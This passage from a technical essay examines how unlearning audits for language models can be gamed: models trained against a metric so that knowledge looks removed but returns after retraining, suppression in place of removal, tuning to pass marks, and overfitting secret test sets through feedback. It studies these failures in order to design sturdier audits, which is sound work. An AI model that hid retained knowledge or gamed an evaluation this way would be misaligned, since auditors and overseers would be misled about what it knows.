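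*OpenUnlearning* found that adding a privacy score moved the top-ranked unlearning method to last place. The study compared eight methods on forgetting, usefulness and privacy, where privacy meant that membership inference gave about the same results as on a retrained model. The team tried 27 settings per method and chose among them by forgetting and usefulness alone, because a developer would not normally have the retrained model needed to score privacy. Gradient difference came first on those two scores, with 0.87. The retrained model would get only about 0.47 by the same formula, so gradient difference had badly overshot, and its privacy score was 0.003.

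The wider suite had caught a bad model. Lee and colleagues then chose settings by a formula that included privacy, and the methods that had failed on privacy did well on it. Gradient difference scored 0.79, NPO rose from 0.06 to 0.88, and AltPO, which trains a model to give plausible alternative answers, rose from 0.06 to 0.95. The comparison is rough because the two studies tried different settings. On UDS, which was not in the formula, gradient difference still scored only 0.52 and NPO 0.62. When Lee and colleagues added UDS to the formula, it picked a different NPO model, which scored about 0.82 on UDS.

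That model may really have forgotten more. But each new metric stopped being an independent check once it was added to the formula, and Lee and colleagues do not compare the two NPO models on any measure outside the formula.

### Training against an internal metric

The third step needs an experiment in which someone trains against a metric and then checks the result by other means. *Measure, Don't Optimize* comes closest, with its metric J-Access. J-Access uses questions that point to an author the model was meant to forget, without giving the name, and keeps only those where the name is missing from the model's answer. It then checks whether any part of the name is among the ten most likely words that a lens reads from the model's middle and later layers. A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as in the original model, and 0 means it is as inaccessible as in a retrained one.

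J-Access was informative on 398 public unlearned models, whose median score was 0.69. In the recovery test, the researchers retrained models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher J-Access recovered sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of training steps needed. The metric could not predict which individual facts would return, so even before anybody optimized it, it was informative only about the model as a whole.

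The researchers then added J-Access to the unlearning loss as a penalty and did three training runs at each penalty weight. The last two rows of the table show ordinary models for comparison.

| Model | J-Access (lower should mean more forgetting) | UDS (higher should mean more forgetting) | Facts recovered after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
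| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep forgetting by UDS | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow forgetting by UDS | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |

Under the penalty, J-Access improved while recovery got worse, the opposite of the pattern among ordinary models. UDS hardly changed, so it also failed to detect the worse recovery. The models with a penalty weight of 5 had a UDS of 0.78, which would pass the 0.77 threshold that Lee and colleagues suggest, although over a third of the facts came back. Lee and colleagues also propose that developers could skip quantization and relearning tests when UDS is good, since UDS predicts their outcome, but doing so here would have left out the only test that revealed the problem.

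The experiment does not show that a developer could pass an audit this way. The penalty reduced J-Access by only 0.12, and with a pass mark of 0.2, all the penalised models would have failed while the deep gradient difference model passed. The experiment also covers only one metric on one benchmark.

No published study appears to have trained a group of models against a metric and then recalculated the metric's AUC. TOFU would make this fairly easy. Researchers could take the 30 models that know the facts, optimize a filter or a penalty on each one's outputs until extraction strength is low, and compare them with the 30 that never learned the facts. The knowledge would still be there because the parameters would be unchanged. Until somebody tries this, a published AUC of 0.9 only shows how well a metric separates models that were not optimized against it.

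### Averages and separate pass marks

A suite with many metrics also needs a rule for turning the scores into one decision. An ordinary average can hide a very low score on one metric. Chen and colleagues compared ten unlearning methods by averaging their scores for forgetting, usefulness, and robustness to attacks. Gradient ascent averaged 0.57, with 0.77 for forgetting, 0.07 for usefulness, and 0.88 for robustness. Its high robustness probably reflects a model too damaged to answer anything. SMFA averaged 0.55 even though it scored zero on six of seven general ability tests.

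The original model, before any unlearning, averaged 0.62. That was higher than three of the ten methods and close to the two that tied for first at 0.65.

The harmonic mean would fix only the first problem. It would cut gradient ascent's score to 0.17, but the original model would still get 0.58, against 0.61 for MIP-Editor, one of the joint winners. Changing how the scores are combined can't fix this, because the forgetting score barely distinguishes the original model (0.69) from the retrained model (0.70). There was little forgetting to measure, since the original answered only 13.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions about the people to be forgotten, and the retrained model 12.5%.

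With a separate pass mark for each test, a strong result cannot hide a failure, but good models fail more often. Suppose that a suite has ten independent tests and that a properly retrained model passes each with a probability of 95%. It passes all ten with a probability of

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

so the suite wrongly fails four good models in ten. To bring that down to 5%, the auditor has to loosen each mark until a good model passes it about 99.5% of the time.

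Looser pass marks also let more bad models through. The comparison of the three rules below assumes that scores follow bell curves and that a model's leftover knowledge shows on only one of the ten tests, where it worsens the score by 2.5 standard deviations.

| Rule | Good model wrongly fails | Model with leftover knowledge passes |
|---|---|---|
| One mark for the average of all ten scores | 5% | 80% |
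| Ten separate marks, 95% each | 40% | 12% |
| Ten separate marks, 99.5% each | 5% | 50% |

When leftover knowledge shows on only one test, separate pass marks, loosened to give the same rate of wrongful failure as the average, catch the model more often than the average does. The average does better when the knowledge shows slightly on every test. If it worsened all ten scores by 0.79 standard deviations, the average would catch the model 80% of the time and the separate marks only 32%. Tuning on a public suite probably makes the first pattern more likely, because developers can work on each test until only the hardest one still shows any leftover knowledge.

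They can also make several attempts, as in the earlier example of 65 candidates. If each of five versions of a bad model has a 12% chance of passing the strict marks, and their errors are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one passes.

Real tests are not independent, so adding more of them causes fewer wrongful failures than adding independent tests would, but also brings less benefit. *OpenUnlearning* gave two of its membership inference metrics, LOSS and Min-K, identical marks for faithfulness, quantization and relearning. Adding Min-K to a suite that already had LOSS would not make the suite much harder to beat. A word-overlap test, a measure of the model's internals and a relearning test are more likely to fail in different ways.

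*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* shows how badly separate pass marks can work in practice. The study combined three requirements in 45 set-ups of small models. In 43 set-ups, the retrained model showed no more knowledge of the forget facts than of similar facts it had never seen. It did well enough on the retained facts in 11, and returned close to its original state after relearning the forget set in 7. It met all three requirements in only one set-up. Of 820 unlearned candidates, 3 met all three.

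The pass mark for retained facts was a bigger problem than the use of three tests. It was so strict that even the original model, which had lost nothing, failed it in 41 set-ups. The researchers therefore set new pass marks around the retrained model's scores, with a tolerance based on how much those scores change when retraining is repeated. Under the new marks, 38 candidates passed, 29 of them from the model family where retraining varied most and the tolerance was widest. With the strictest tolerance applied to every family, only 4 passed.

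An auditor could copy this procedure only with several retrained models, which do not exist for most large language models. The study's certificate also applies only to unlearned models whose developers did not know how it worked, a condition that a published suite cannot meet.

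## Test sets that only the auditor holds

An auditor can also publish the scope and keep the test back. Developers would then know what their models have to forget, but only the auditor would hold the questions, which form a secret test set. The case for doing this rests on three premises:

1. A developer cannot fit a model to test items it has not seen.
2. The hidden items represent the knowledge that the model should have lost.
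3. The items stay secret while the auditor uses them.

If all three hold, a developer's best chance of passing is to make the model forget.

### What an auditor can hide

Machine learning relies on unseen data to catch overfitting, and a test without it can be badly misleading. *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification* shows that a model can be over 99% accurate on a fixed audit dataset but less than 30% accurate on fresh samples of the same kind.

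An auditor can keep only part of an unlearning test secret. It can hide the items, their format and, to some extent, the metrics. A developer that does not know whether the score will depend on multiple-choice accuracy or word overlap cannot tune to either. But the developer has to know what counts as success, such as whether a refusal is good enough. It also has to know what the model must unlearn, and if that is a list of songs or documents, the list reveals most of the test items.

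An auditor can avoid this last problem by collecting the developer's unlearning method instead of a finished model and running it on private data.

### Private forget data at SemEval

SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, included one on unlearning in 2025, described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The organisers collected 1,387 short documents: invented stories, invented biographies with made-up phone numbers and addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They trained two open models, versions of OLMo with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorise the documents. They then assigned about half to the forget set and half to the retain set, and released part of each for practice.

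Contest organisers usually ask for finished models and test them on private data. In this contest, entrants would have needed the private forget documents to unlearn them. An entrant with the private documents could have trained an original OLMo on only the retain documents and submitted that, which would have scored well without any unlearning. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore asked for code, ran it on the private documents and tested the resulting models. Each team could submit up to five code files, and the best eligible one counted.

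The final score was the average of three numbers. The first combined 12 measures of how well the model completed the documents and answered questions about them, with credit for failing on the forget set and succeeding on the retain set. The second came from membership inference, and the third was accuracy on MMLU. To stop entrants from winning with a ruined model, the organisers disqualified any 7-billion-parameter entry whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, three quarters of the original model's. Twenty-four teams sent in more than 100 submissions. The table shows the five leading entries for the larger model and one disqualified entry.

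| Team | Forgetting and retention | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

SHA256 had the highest final score, but its MMLU accuracy of 0.275 was close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the model had lost most of its general knowledge along with the forget documents. The method worked very well on the private data, so that data did not reveal the problem, but a separate pass mark on a public test did.

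Entrants seem to have tuned their methods to that pass mark too. The MMLU scores fell into two clusters, one on each side of 0.371, with most above it. Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that entrants deliberately set their methods to stop unlearning before accuracy dropped too far. The winning model was also visibly damaged. Its MMLU accuracy had fallen from 0.494 to 0.443, and it reportedly produced garbage in response to certain prompts.

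The private documents may not have been entirely secret. The model must have already memorised them, or there would have been nothing to unlearn in the final round, and every entrant presumably had a copy of the model. A determined entrant might have extracted some of the documents from it, though there is no sign that anyone did.

When the auditor runs the developer's code, a pass shows that the method works on new documents of a certain kind, whereas most certificates would concern one particular model. An auditor could reasonably use this design to certify a company's routine for handling deletion requests, since the company will apply the same routine to thousands of requests the auditor never sees. The design is much less suitable for certifying that dangerous knowledge has been removed, because a method that removes invented phone numbers may do little to remove knowledge of virology.

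### ZJUKLAB's two membership scores

*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's own test results alongside the official ones, so readers can see what the private data changed. The team trained two versions of the larger model, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, and merged them.

The contest measured membership inference by its AUC. Here, that is the chance that the test rates a random document from the forget set as more familiar to the model than a random similar document the model never saw. An AUC of 0.5 means that the test cannot tell them apart, so the organisers scored

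1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|.

On the practice data, the merged model had an AUC of 0.501, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.998. On the private data, the official score was 0.048. Working backwards,

|AUC − 0.5| = (1 − 0.048) / 2 = 0.476,

so the AUC was either 0.976 or 0.024. At 0.976, the model would still have recognised nearly all the forget documents. At 0.024, it would have found them far stranger than documents it had never seen, which also gives away that somebody tried to delete them. Ramakrishna and colleagues took the low score as a sign of incomplete removal. But 0.024 is more likely, because the team did very well on the contest's other tests of forgetting, and because the version that forgot too much had an AUC of 0.022 on the practice data.

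Some of the near-perfect membership score could come from overfitting, because Xu and colleagues chose their merging setup by its practice results. They compared five ways of merging and three settings for how much of each version's changes to keep, then used the combination with the best final score, 0.806. The next best way of merging reached only 0.561. But the other two components carried over almost exactly. Forgetting and retention went from 0.939 to 0.944, and MMLU accuracy from 0.480 to 0.471.

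Xu and colleagues suggest that the practice and private datasets differed. They also found that the ordinary OLMo model, without the contest's extra training, had an AUC of 0.46 on the practice data, so the two groups of documents were not perfectly matched. But a shift of 0.04 lowers the score by only 0.08. Good results were also possible on the private data, where AILS-NTUA and SHA256 scored 0.847 and 0.894. However, most teams' membership scores for this model were close to zero, so ZJUKLAB's failure was not unusual.

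The most plausible account combines the two explanations. The membership score is highest when the AUC is in the middle of its range, and ZJUKLAB got there by balancing a version with an AUC of 0.022 against one with 0.818. A small change in the documents, or in the resulting number of training steps, could easily upset that balance. Tuning a balance that holds on only one dataset is a form of overfitting, even if nobody meant to game the test. The organisers could check for this by pooling all the documents, splitting them at random several times and rerunning ZJUKLAB's code on each split. If the membership score varied widely, the balance was fragile, but if it stayed near 1 on every split, the cause was something about the official split.

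Whatever the cause, the private run was worth having. It cut the final score from 0.806 to 0.487.

### Hidden questions of a familiar kind

Xu and colleagues found another fault in their model that the contest's private data had not revealed. They wrote 50 general-knowledge questions that followed the patterns of the forget questions, and unlearning lowered the model's score on them from 0.88 to 0.35. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the model replied with a string of sixes. Although the contest kept its private questions secret, they covered only the forget and retain documents, and its general-knowledge test was multiple-choice, so neither would have shown this fault.

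A hidden set drawn at random from a pool of questions represents that pool, but the pool may not represent the knowledge in the scope. Hidden questions will catch a model that has learned to fail only the published ones. But researchers can also make models withhold a whole subject, including on questions they have never seen, so a model that fails a hidden set may still have the knowledge.

Hidden questions therefore test the breadth of forgetting but not its depth. They test breadth better when they differ in kind from anything the developer has practised on, so keeping the format secret matters more than keeping each question secret. The format is also harder to protect, because training on one leaked question out of a thousand would barely change the model's score, but that question would show the developer that the test asks for short written answers.

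### What a reported score gives away

A secret test set can also become unreliable without leaking, since a developer who learns how each model scored can use the scores to choose the next one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 practice items and 10,000 secret ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could truly predict more than 50% of the labels. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to match the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them to make predictions. These were over 63% accurate on the secret set but no better than chance on fresh items.

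How much a developer can learn depends on how many different answers the auditor might give. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that n random secret items make it look better than it is by a margin of ε or more is at most e^(−2ε²n). A developer who adapts to feedback does not choose in advance, but it can respond differently only when the feedback differs. If all possible histories of feedback lead to N possible submissions, the chance that any of them benefits from such an error is at most

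N × e^(−2ε²n).

To keep this below 5%, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(N / 0.05) / (2ε²).

Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting for SparseValidate, an algorithm that gives only yes-or-no answers. The table applies the same counting to a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Feedback after each attempt | Items needed for 5 attempts | Items needed for 65 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, ending with the first pass | 900 | 1,400 |
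| One of five grades | 1,900 | 21,000 |
| Score to a tenth of a point | 6,100 | 89,000 |

Pass-or-fail feedback reveals so little because a developer who keeps failing gets the same reply every time. It could have listed all its submissions in advance, so N is just the number of attempts. Exact scores allow about 1,000 different replies to each attempt, so the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of attempts.

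These guarantees cover the worst case, and a typical developer would learn much less. Even if the auditor reports only pass or fail, each attempt gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. In the earlier example with 408 chemistry questions, the chance of at least one lucky pass was about 60% with 65 candidates, and it would be about 7% with five official attempts.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

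A pass-or-fail result doesn't give a developer much help in improving a model. Computer scientists have looked for ways to give more feedback without using up the secret test set, and the two best-known methods date from 2015.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout assumes that the developer has practice items from the same pool. Applied to certification, their main algorithm, Thresholdout, would work like this:

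1. The developer submits a model, and the auditor scores it on both the practice set and the secret set.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the auditor returns the practice score. The developer learns only that this score was about right.
3. If they differ by more, the auditor returns the secret score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
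4. When the budget runs out, the auditor stops answering.

The threshold also contains noise, so the developer cannot find its exact position by trial and error. Honest progress costs nothing, since a model that does equally well on both sets leaves the budget untouched. With k submissions, an allowed error of τ and a failure probability of β, filling in the constants from one version of the proof gives

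n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4k/β) / τ².

The number of submissions, k, appears only inside a logarithm, so doubling it from 65 to 130 raises the number of items required by 8%. But the constant is so large that the auditor would need about 26 million items for 65 submissions, a budget of 5, an error of 5 points and a 5% failure probability. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in the proof for direct use. In their experiment with random labels, much looser settings and 10,000 secret items were enough to prevent the overfitting.

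*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a method designed for contests with a public ranking. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by at least a fixed step, and then rounds it. Suppose that lower is better, the step is 2 points and a team's best score is 30%. A submission that scores 29% still appears as 30%, while one that scores 26.3% appears as 26%. Teams therefore cannot learn from small fluctuations, and the published score can improve only a limited number of times.

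Blum and Hardt compared this with the usual practice of reporting every score almost exactly. They used a simple attack in which someone submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that happened to do better than half, and takes a majority vote among them. With k submissions and n secret items, the attack can inflate the final score by an amount proportional to

√(k/n).

Under the Ladder, the error is at most proportional to

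(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

whatever the participant does. Ignoring the slowly changing logarithm of n, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions multiplies the first quantity by 10 and the second by only about 1.4. For a rough idea of the sizes, take 4,000 yes-or-no items and 1,000 random submissions. With exact scores, the majority vote would appear to be about 61% accurate. With the Ladder, the same attack would inflate the score by no more than 2 or 3 points. The true accuracy is 50% in both cases.

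The Ladder's guarantee also requires a large test. With a step of 5 points and a further 5 points allowed for sampling error, Blum and Hardt's formula gives about 38,000 items for 65 submissions and about 50,000 items for 1,000 submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the method by adding randomness, so that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of test items. To halve the error, an auditor would then need about 5.7 times as many items instead of 8 times.

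Real contestants often do less damage than these bounds allow. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-rating contest on the machine learning competition site Kaggle. Kaggle reported nearly exact scores on 3,600 items throughout the contest, yet the leading entries did about as well on the 8,400 items kept for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest that many people use a secret set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one, which amounts to following the Ladder voluntarily. A developer waiting for a certificate for a product might show less restraint.

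For a certificate, the safest arrangement is to let developers practise on separate public items, allow them a few official attempts and tell them only whether they passed. A developer that fails may reasonably ask why. The auditor can name a broad area, such as retained knowledge, but each extra detail increases the number of possible replies and reveals more about the secret test. The auditor should also count attempts per company. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, so a company with ten subsidiaries, each with its own account, could require ten times as many items.

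SemEval's limit of five code files per team was sensible by this standard, but counting only each team's best file let luck raise its score. If five entries are equally good and their errors are independent, the best will on average score about 1.2 standard errors above their true level.

All these guarantees concern the difference between a model's score on the secret items and its score on fresh items from the same pool. They don't help if the pool itself is a poor test of forgetting.

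### AILuminate, a working example

Nobody yet runs a secret test for unlearning certificates, but AILuminate does something similar for chatbot safety. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include many AI companies, and it tests whether chatbots give harmful answers in 12 hazard categories. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists hidden and practice prompts among the benchmark's five core components.

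According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test, all drawn from the same pool. Developers can see how the practice test classified each prompt, but after the official test they get only a report of grades, with no record of individual prompts. The models that judge the answers are also private. Under MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, developers may publish only official results, so they can't advertise practice scores.

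There are five overall grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful answers as a reference system gives. If the reference system gave harmful answers to 1% of the prompts, any chatbot with between 60 and 180 harmful answers out of 12,000 would be "Good", and a developer that went from 100 to 90 would see no change in its grade. This is the kind of coarse feedback that the theory recommends. But the report also grades each of the 12 hazard categories, which allows up to 5^12, or about 244 million, combinations of grades. In the worst case, a developer could learn more from those grades than from one exact overall score, which has only 12,001 possible values.

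MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, because their practice scores would then no longer predict the official ones. Testing on the hidden prompts would reveal such training if the model had learned only particular prompts, but would be less likely to reveal it if the model had adapted to the style that both sets share. MLCommons' *Technical Users* also describes an online practice test that uses the same private judging models as the official one, so developers can learn how those models behave before the official test.

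The two pages give conflicting accounts of how separate the sets are. One describes the freely available demo as a 10% sample of the practice prompts, and the other describes it as a 10% sample of the official test. The first description is more plausible because MLCommons lists the official prompts as confidential. If the second were right, about 1,200 of the 12,000 hidden prompts would be public.

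AILuminate does not test whether a chatbot is useful, and MLCommons concedes that a chatbot could avoid every harmful answer without producing anything helpful. An unlearning test that copied this design would also need hidden questions about knowledge the model should retain, or a model that refused everything would pass.

Hidden prompts can also leak when the auditor sends them to a model. AILuminate tests many chatbots over the internet, so its prompts pass through the servers of the companies it is grading. MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data. Auditors have so far relied mainly on contracts and on promises not to keep logs.

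In August 2026, Google tried a technical solution with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how they ran a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters. This protects the questions in transit, but the developer can still learn from any results the auditor reports.

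MLCommons does not expect its test prompts to stay secret. *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) cites BenchRisk, an independent assessment of 26 AI benchmarks, which gave MLCommons' AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5. Even so, MLCommons writes that AILuminate "will still degrade over time", and it keeps reserve prompts to replace those that no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones.

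## Evaluations that change from round to round

MLCommons' reserve prompts are a small example of a rotating evaluation, a test whose items or tasks the auditor replaces or redraws between rounds. An auditor can write new items of the same kind, choose at random among several kinds of task, or add kinds the test did not cover before, and each of these changes solves a different problem.

### New items, random tasks and wider tests

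Writing new items from the same pool protects against leaked questions. In a well-known example from 2023, cited by Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Some researchers generate new items automatically, as Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) do in *GENSTRAT* with two-player games. An unlearning auditor could write 400 new virology questions every year.

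New test questions do little against a developer who has adapted to the type of question, as with ECO's topic-line classifier. They also don't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the strongest. Meta reportedly did this with 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, even though the site's users constantly supply new prompts.

Choosing the kinds of task at random makes the format harder to predict. An auditor might have ten kinds of probe, including multiple-choice questions, written answers and tests after a little retraining, and draw two of them for each round. Secrecy can have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, models have to find the best move in a variant of a well-known game, which Epoch AI keeps secret so that nobody can prepare for it.

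Both methods are limited to the kinds of task the auditor already has, and an auditor might need to add new ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark, adds varied multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts, and tests whether the forgotten knowledge can be recovered. Models that no longer revealed the knowledge when asked directly still revealed it through other lines of reasoning, and it was often easy to recover. An auditor who only reworded the direct questions would have missed this.

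### A game between an evaluator and a developer

In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues use game theory to study how such changes affect a developer's incentives. Their game has one evaluator and one developer. F is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and |F| is the number of tasks in it. A task can be anything that gives a model a score, from a single prompt to a whole dataset. Each player knows some of the tasks, and some may be unknown to both.

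The evaluator wants a model that does well across all of F, with each task weighted by its importance. The developer only wants a high published score. They move in this order:

1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score them.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator carries out any random draw and publishes the score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer will choose the model that scores best on that list, regardless of how it does on other tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that for any list that leaves something out, they can construct an extra task that matters a great deal and on which some other model would have been better. A fixed test may still work well in practice, since work on the listed tasks can also help with others, but it gives the developer no reason to ensure that it does.

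If the evaluator keeps its pool of tasks secret and draws one at random, the developer's best choice is the model with the highest expected score given its beliefs about the pool. Suppose the pool contains only coding and mathematics tasks, but the developer thinks there is a one in five chance of a law task. Improving the model at law then raises the score the developer expects, so the developer has an incentive to work on a subject that the evaluator has no way to test.

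This works only because the developer overestimates the evaluator. If its beliefs happen to match the true importance of every task, it will choose the best model for society. Otherwise, the loss to society is at most

4B × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs are from the true importance of the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. B is the largest difference in score that two models can have on any one task.

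In the first round, the benefit comes from keeping the tasks secret, not from choosing them at random. The proof shows that the developer's expected score on one random task equals its expected average over the whole secret pool. Using every task in the pool would therefore create the same incentive and give a less noisy score. Drawing only a few tasks helps when more rounds will follow, because the developer learns less about the pool.

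### What each round gives away

Suppose that the evaluator draws k tasks in each round and the developer sees which ones they were. After t rounds, it has seen kt draws and can start to specialise in whatever the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most

4B × kt / (kt + |F|).

A small k keeps this bound low but makes the score less reliable. If a model's scores on different tasks have variance σ², the variance of its average over k tasks is about σ²/k when k is much smaller than the pool. The table assumes a pool of 1,000 tasks, ten rounds, and task scores with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

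| Tasks shown per round | Standard error of the score | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 0.04B |
| 10 | 6.3 points | 0.36B |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 1.33B |

The last bound is trivial because the loss can never exceed B. The formula is informative only while kt is below |F|/3, which is 333 draws in this example.

The formula is looser than necessary because the proof bounds two differences separately and adds the results. Bounding them together gives 2B instead of 4B. With 50 tasks per round, the limit would then be 0.67B, and the formula would stay informative until kt reached |F|.

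A more serious weakness is the assumption about how quickly the developer learns. The proof assumes that the developer knows every task in F, starts with correct beliefs about the tasks' importance, and holds those beliefs as firmly as if they rested on |F| earlier observations. If the beliefs were worth only 100 observations, 100 would replace 1,000 in the formula, and ten tasks per round would give a useless bound of 2B.

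The bound is also a worst case, so the loss may not grow. Learning what the evaluator tests does harm only if the evaluator's pool is a biased sample of what matters, because a developer that specialised in a perfectly representative pool would be doing what society wanted.

### Adding tasks in a simulation

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They took 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions and used a statistical model to explain the right and wrong answers in terms of eight underlying skills. From this they built 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only the 90 that required none of four hidden skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the eight skills, so putting more into one left less for the others.

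When the evaluator published test tasks, the result for society stayed well below the best possible, no matter how many of the 90 tasks it published. When the evaluator used a secret random task, the result approached the best possible if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks of its own. A developer that knew about fewer skills did worse because it could not prepare for tasks it had never thought of.

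Over 200 rounds of the game, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never changed its pool of tasks, and it grew faster when more tasks were shown per round. In other runs, the evaluator looked for gaps in the test before each round and was more likely to find one in an area the test badly neglected. When it found a gap, it moved a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks around it. With ρ at 10% or 20%, the loss rose at first and then fell. Total loss over the 200 rounds ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7. The worst results came from showing many tasks and rarely updating the test, which is how many public benchmarks work.

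The added tasks were new to the test but had been part of F from the start. Drawing more questions from the old pool would not have helped, because they would have had the same bias. Truong and colleagues suggest that a real evaluator could find gaps in a test through users' reports of failures, reviews of which languages or types of reasoning the test covers, and checks on whether rankings change with the choice of tasks.

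The simulation is stronger evidence than the theorem that extension restores good incentives. In the theorem, the part of the bound that comes from the original bias is multiplied by 1 − ρ each round, so with ρ at 10% it falls to about 35% of its original size after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. But the bound also has a permanent remainder, because each correction is imprecise. In the paper's check, this remainder was about 0.4, far above the losses in the simulation.

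The paper's formula for the best number of tasks per round is only a rough guide. With ρ at 1%, it gives about 10 tasks, but 3 worked best in the simulation. With ρ at 10%, it gives about 12, but 34 worked best, though Truong and colleagues point out that a wide range of numbers did almost equally well.

Real evaluators may struggle to extend their tests this quickly. HELM, Stanford's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

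### Where the model fits unlearning badly

The game is about gaining abilities, but a model passes an unlearning test by failing to answer questions correctly. In the simulation, a developer that does not know which skill will be tested has to spread a limited budget over all of them. In unlearning, a model that refuses every question about viruses gets top marks on every forget question, including kinds its developer did not anticipate. Uncertainty about the test could therefore encourage developers to suppress whole topics.

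The trade-off returns if the secret pool also contains retain questions, especially on subjects close to the forbidden one. The developer then has to make the model fail on the forbidden subject while preserving its other knowledge, without knowing which retain questions the auditor will ask. This still doesn't reward the developer for removing knowledge rather than hiding it. A task in this game can be any measurement of the model, so the auditor can reward removal by adding tasks to the pool that retrain the model before testing it.

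Truong and colleagues also assume that a developer can raise its score only by improving at the tested tasks. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) uses a similar game with several competing developers, each of which has a hidden true quality and can inflate its score. That is closer to unlearning, where a developer can inflate its score by suppressing knowledge instead of removing it.

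Another difficulty is that a random draw broadens a developer's work only if the developer believes an unfamiliar task might come up. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that these beliefs cannot always be measured and may not be consistent. If an auditor has used only multiple-choice questions for five years, developers will probably expect more of them. Since the scope is public, the auditor can keep developers uncertain only about how it will test for the knowledge.

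Finally, the developer in the game wants the highest expected score, while an applicant for a certificate only needs to pass. Suppose that an auditor draws two of its ten kinds of probe, and a model would fail on exactly one kind. The chance that the draw misses that kind is 8/10, so the model passes 80% of the time. If the developer can try three times with a new draw each time, the chance of at least one pass is

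1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

If it must instead pass once a year for five years, with one attempt each year, the chance of keeping the certificate throughout is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

Random draws are therefore much more useful for renewals than for a single approval, provided that the auditor limits the number of attempts.

### Putting different rounds on one scale

When the questions change, their difficulty may change too. A model that answers 34% of this year's forget questions has not necessarily kept more knowledge than one that answered 30% of last year's. Exam boards solve the same problem by equating, which means converting scores on one version of a test to the scale of another. They often use anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions. *Equating Test Scores* (Lord, 1954) covers two tests linked by a third "anchor" test.

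Suppose that a model passes in 2026 if it answers at most 30% of the forget questions correctly. The models tested that year average 34% on the main questions and 30% on the anchors. In 2027, a different group of models averages 40% on new main questions and 30% on the same anchors. Because the two groups did equally well on the anchors, the auditor concludes that they know the same amount and that the new main questions are 6 points easier. The equivalent pass mark for 2027 is 36%.

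If the 2027 models had averaged 33% on the anchors, the auditor would have attributed 3 of the 6 points to the models and 3 to the questions, and set the mark at 33%. This simple version assumes that a one-point difference on the anchors corresponds to a one-point difference on the main questions.

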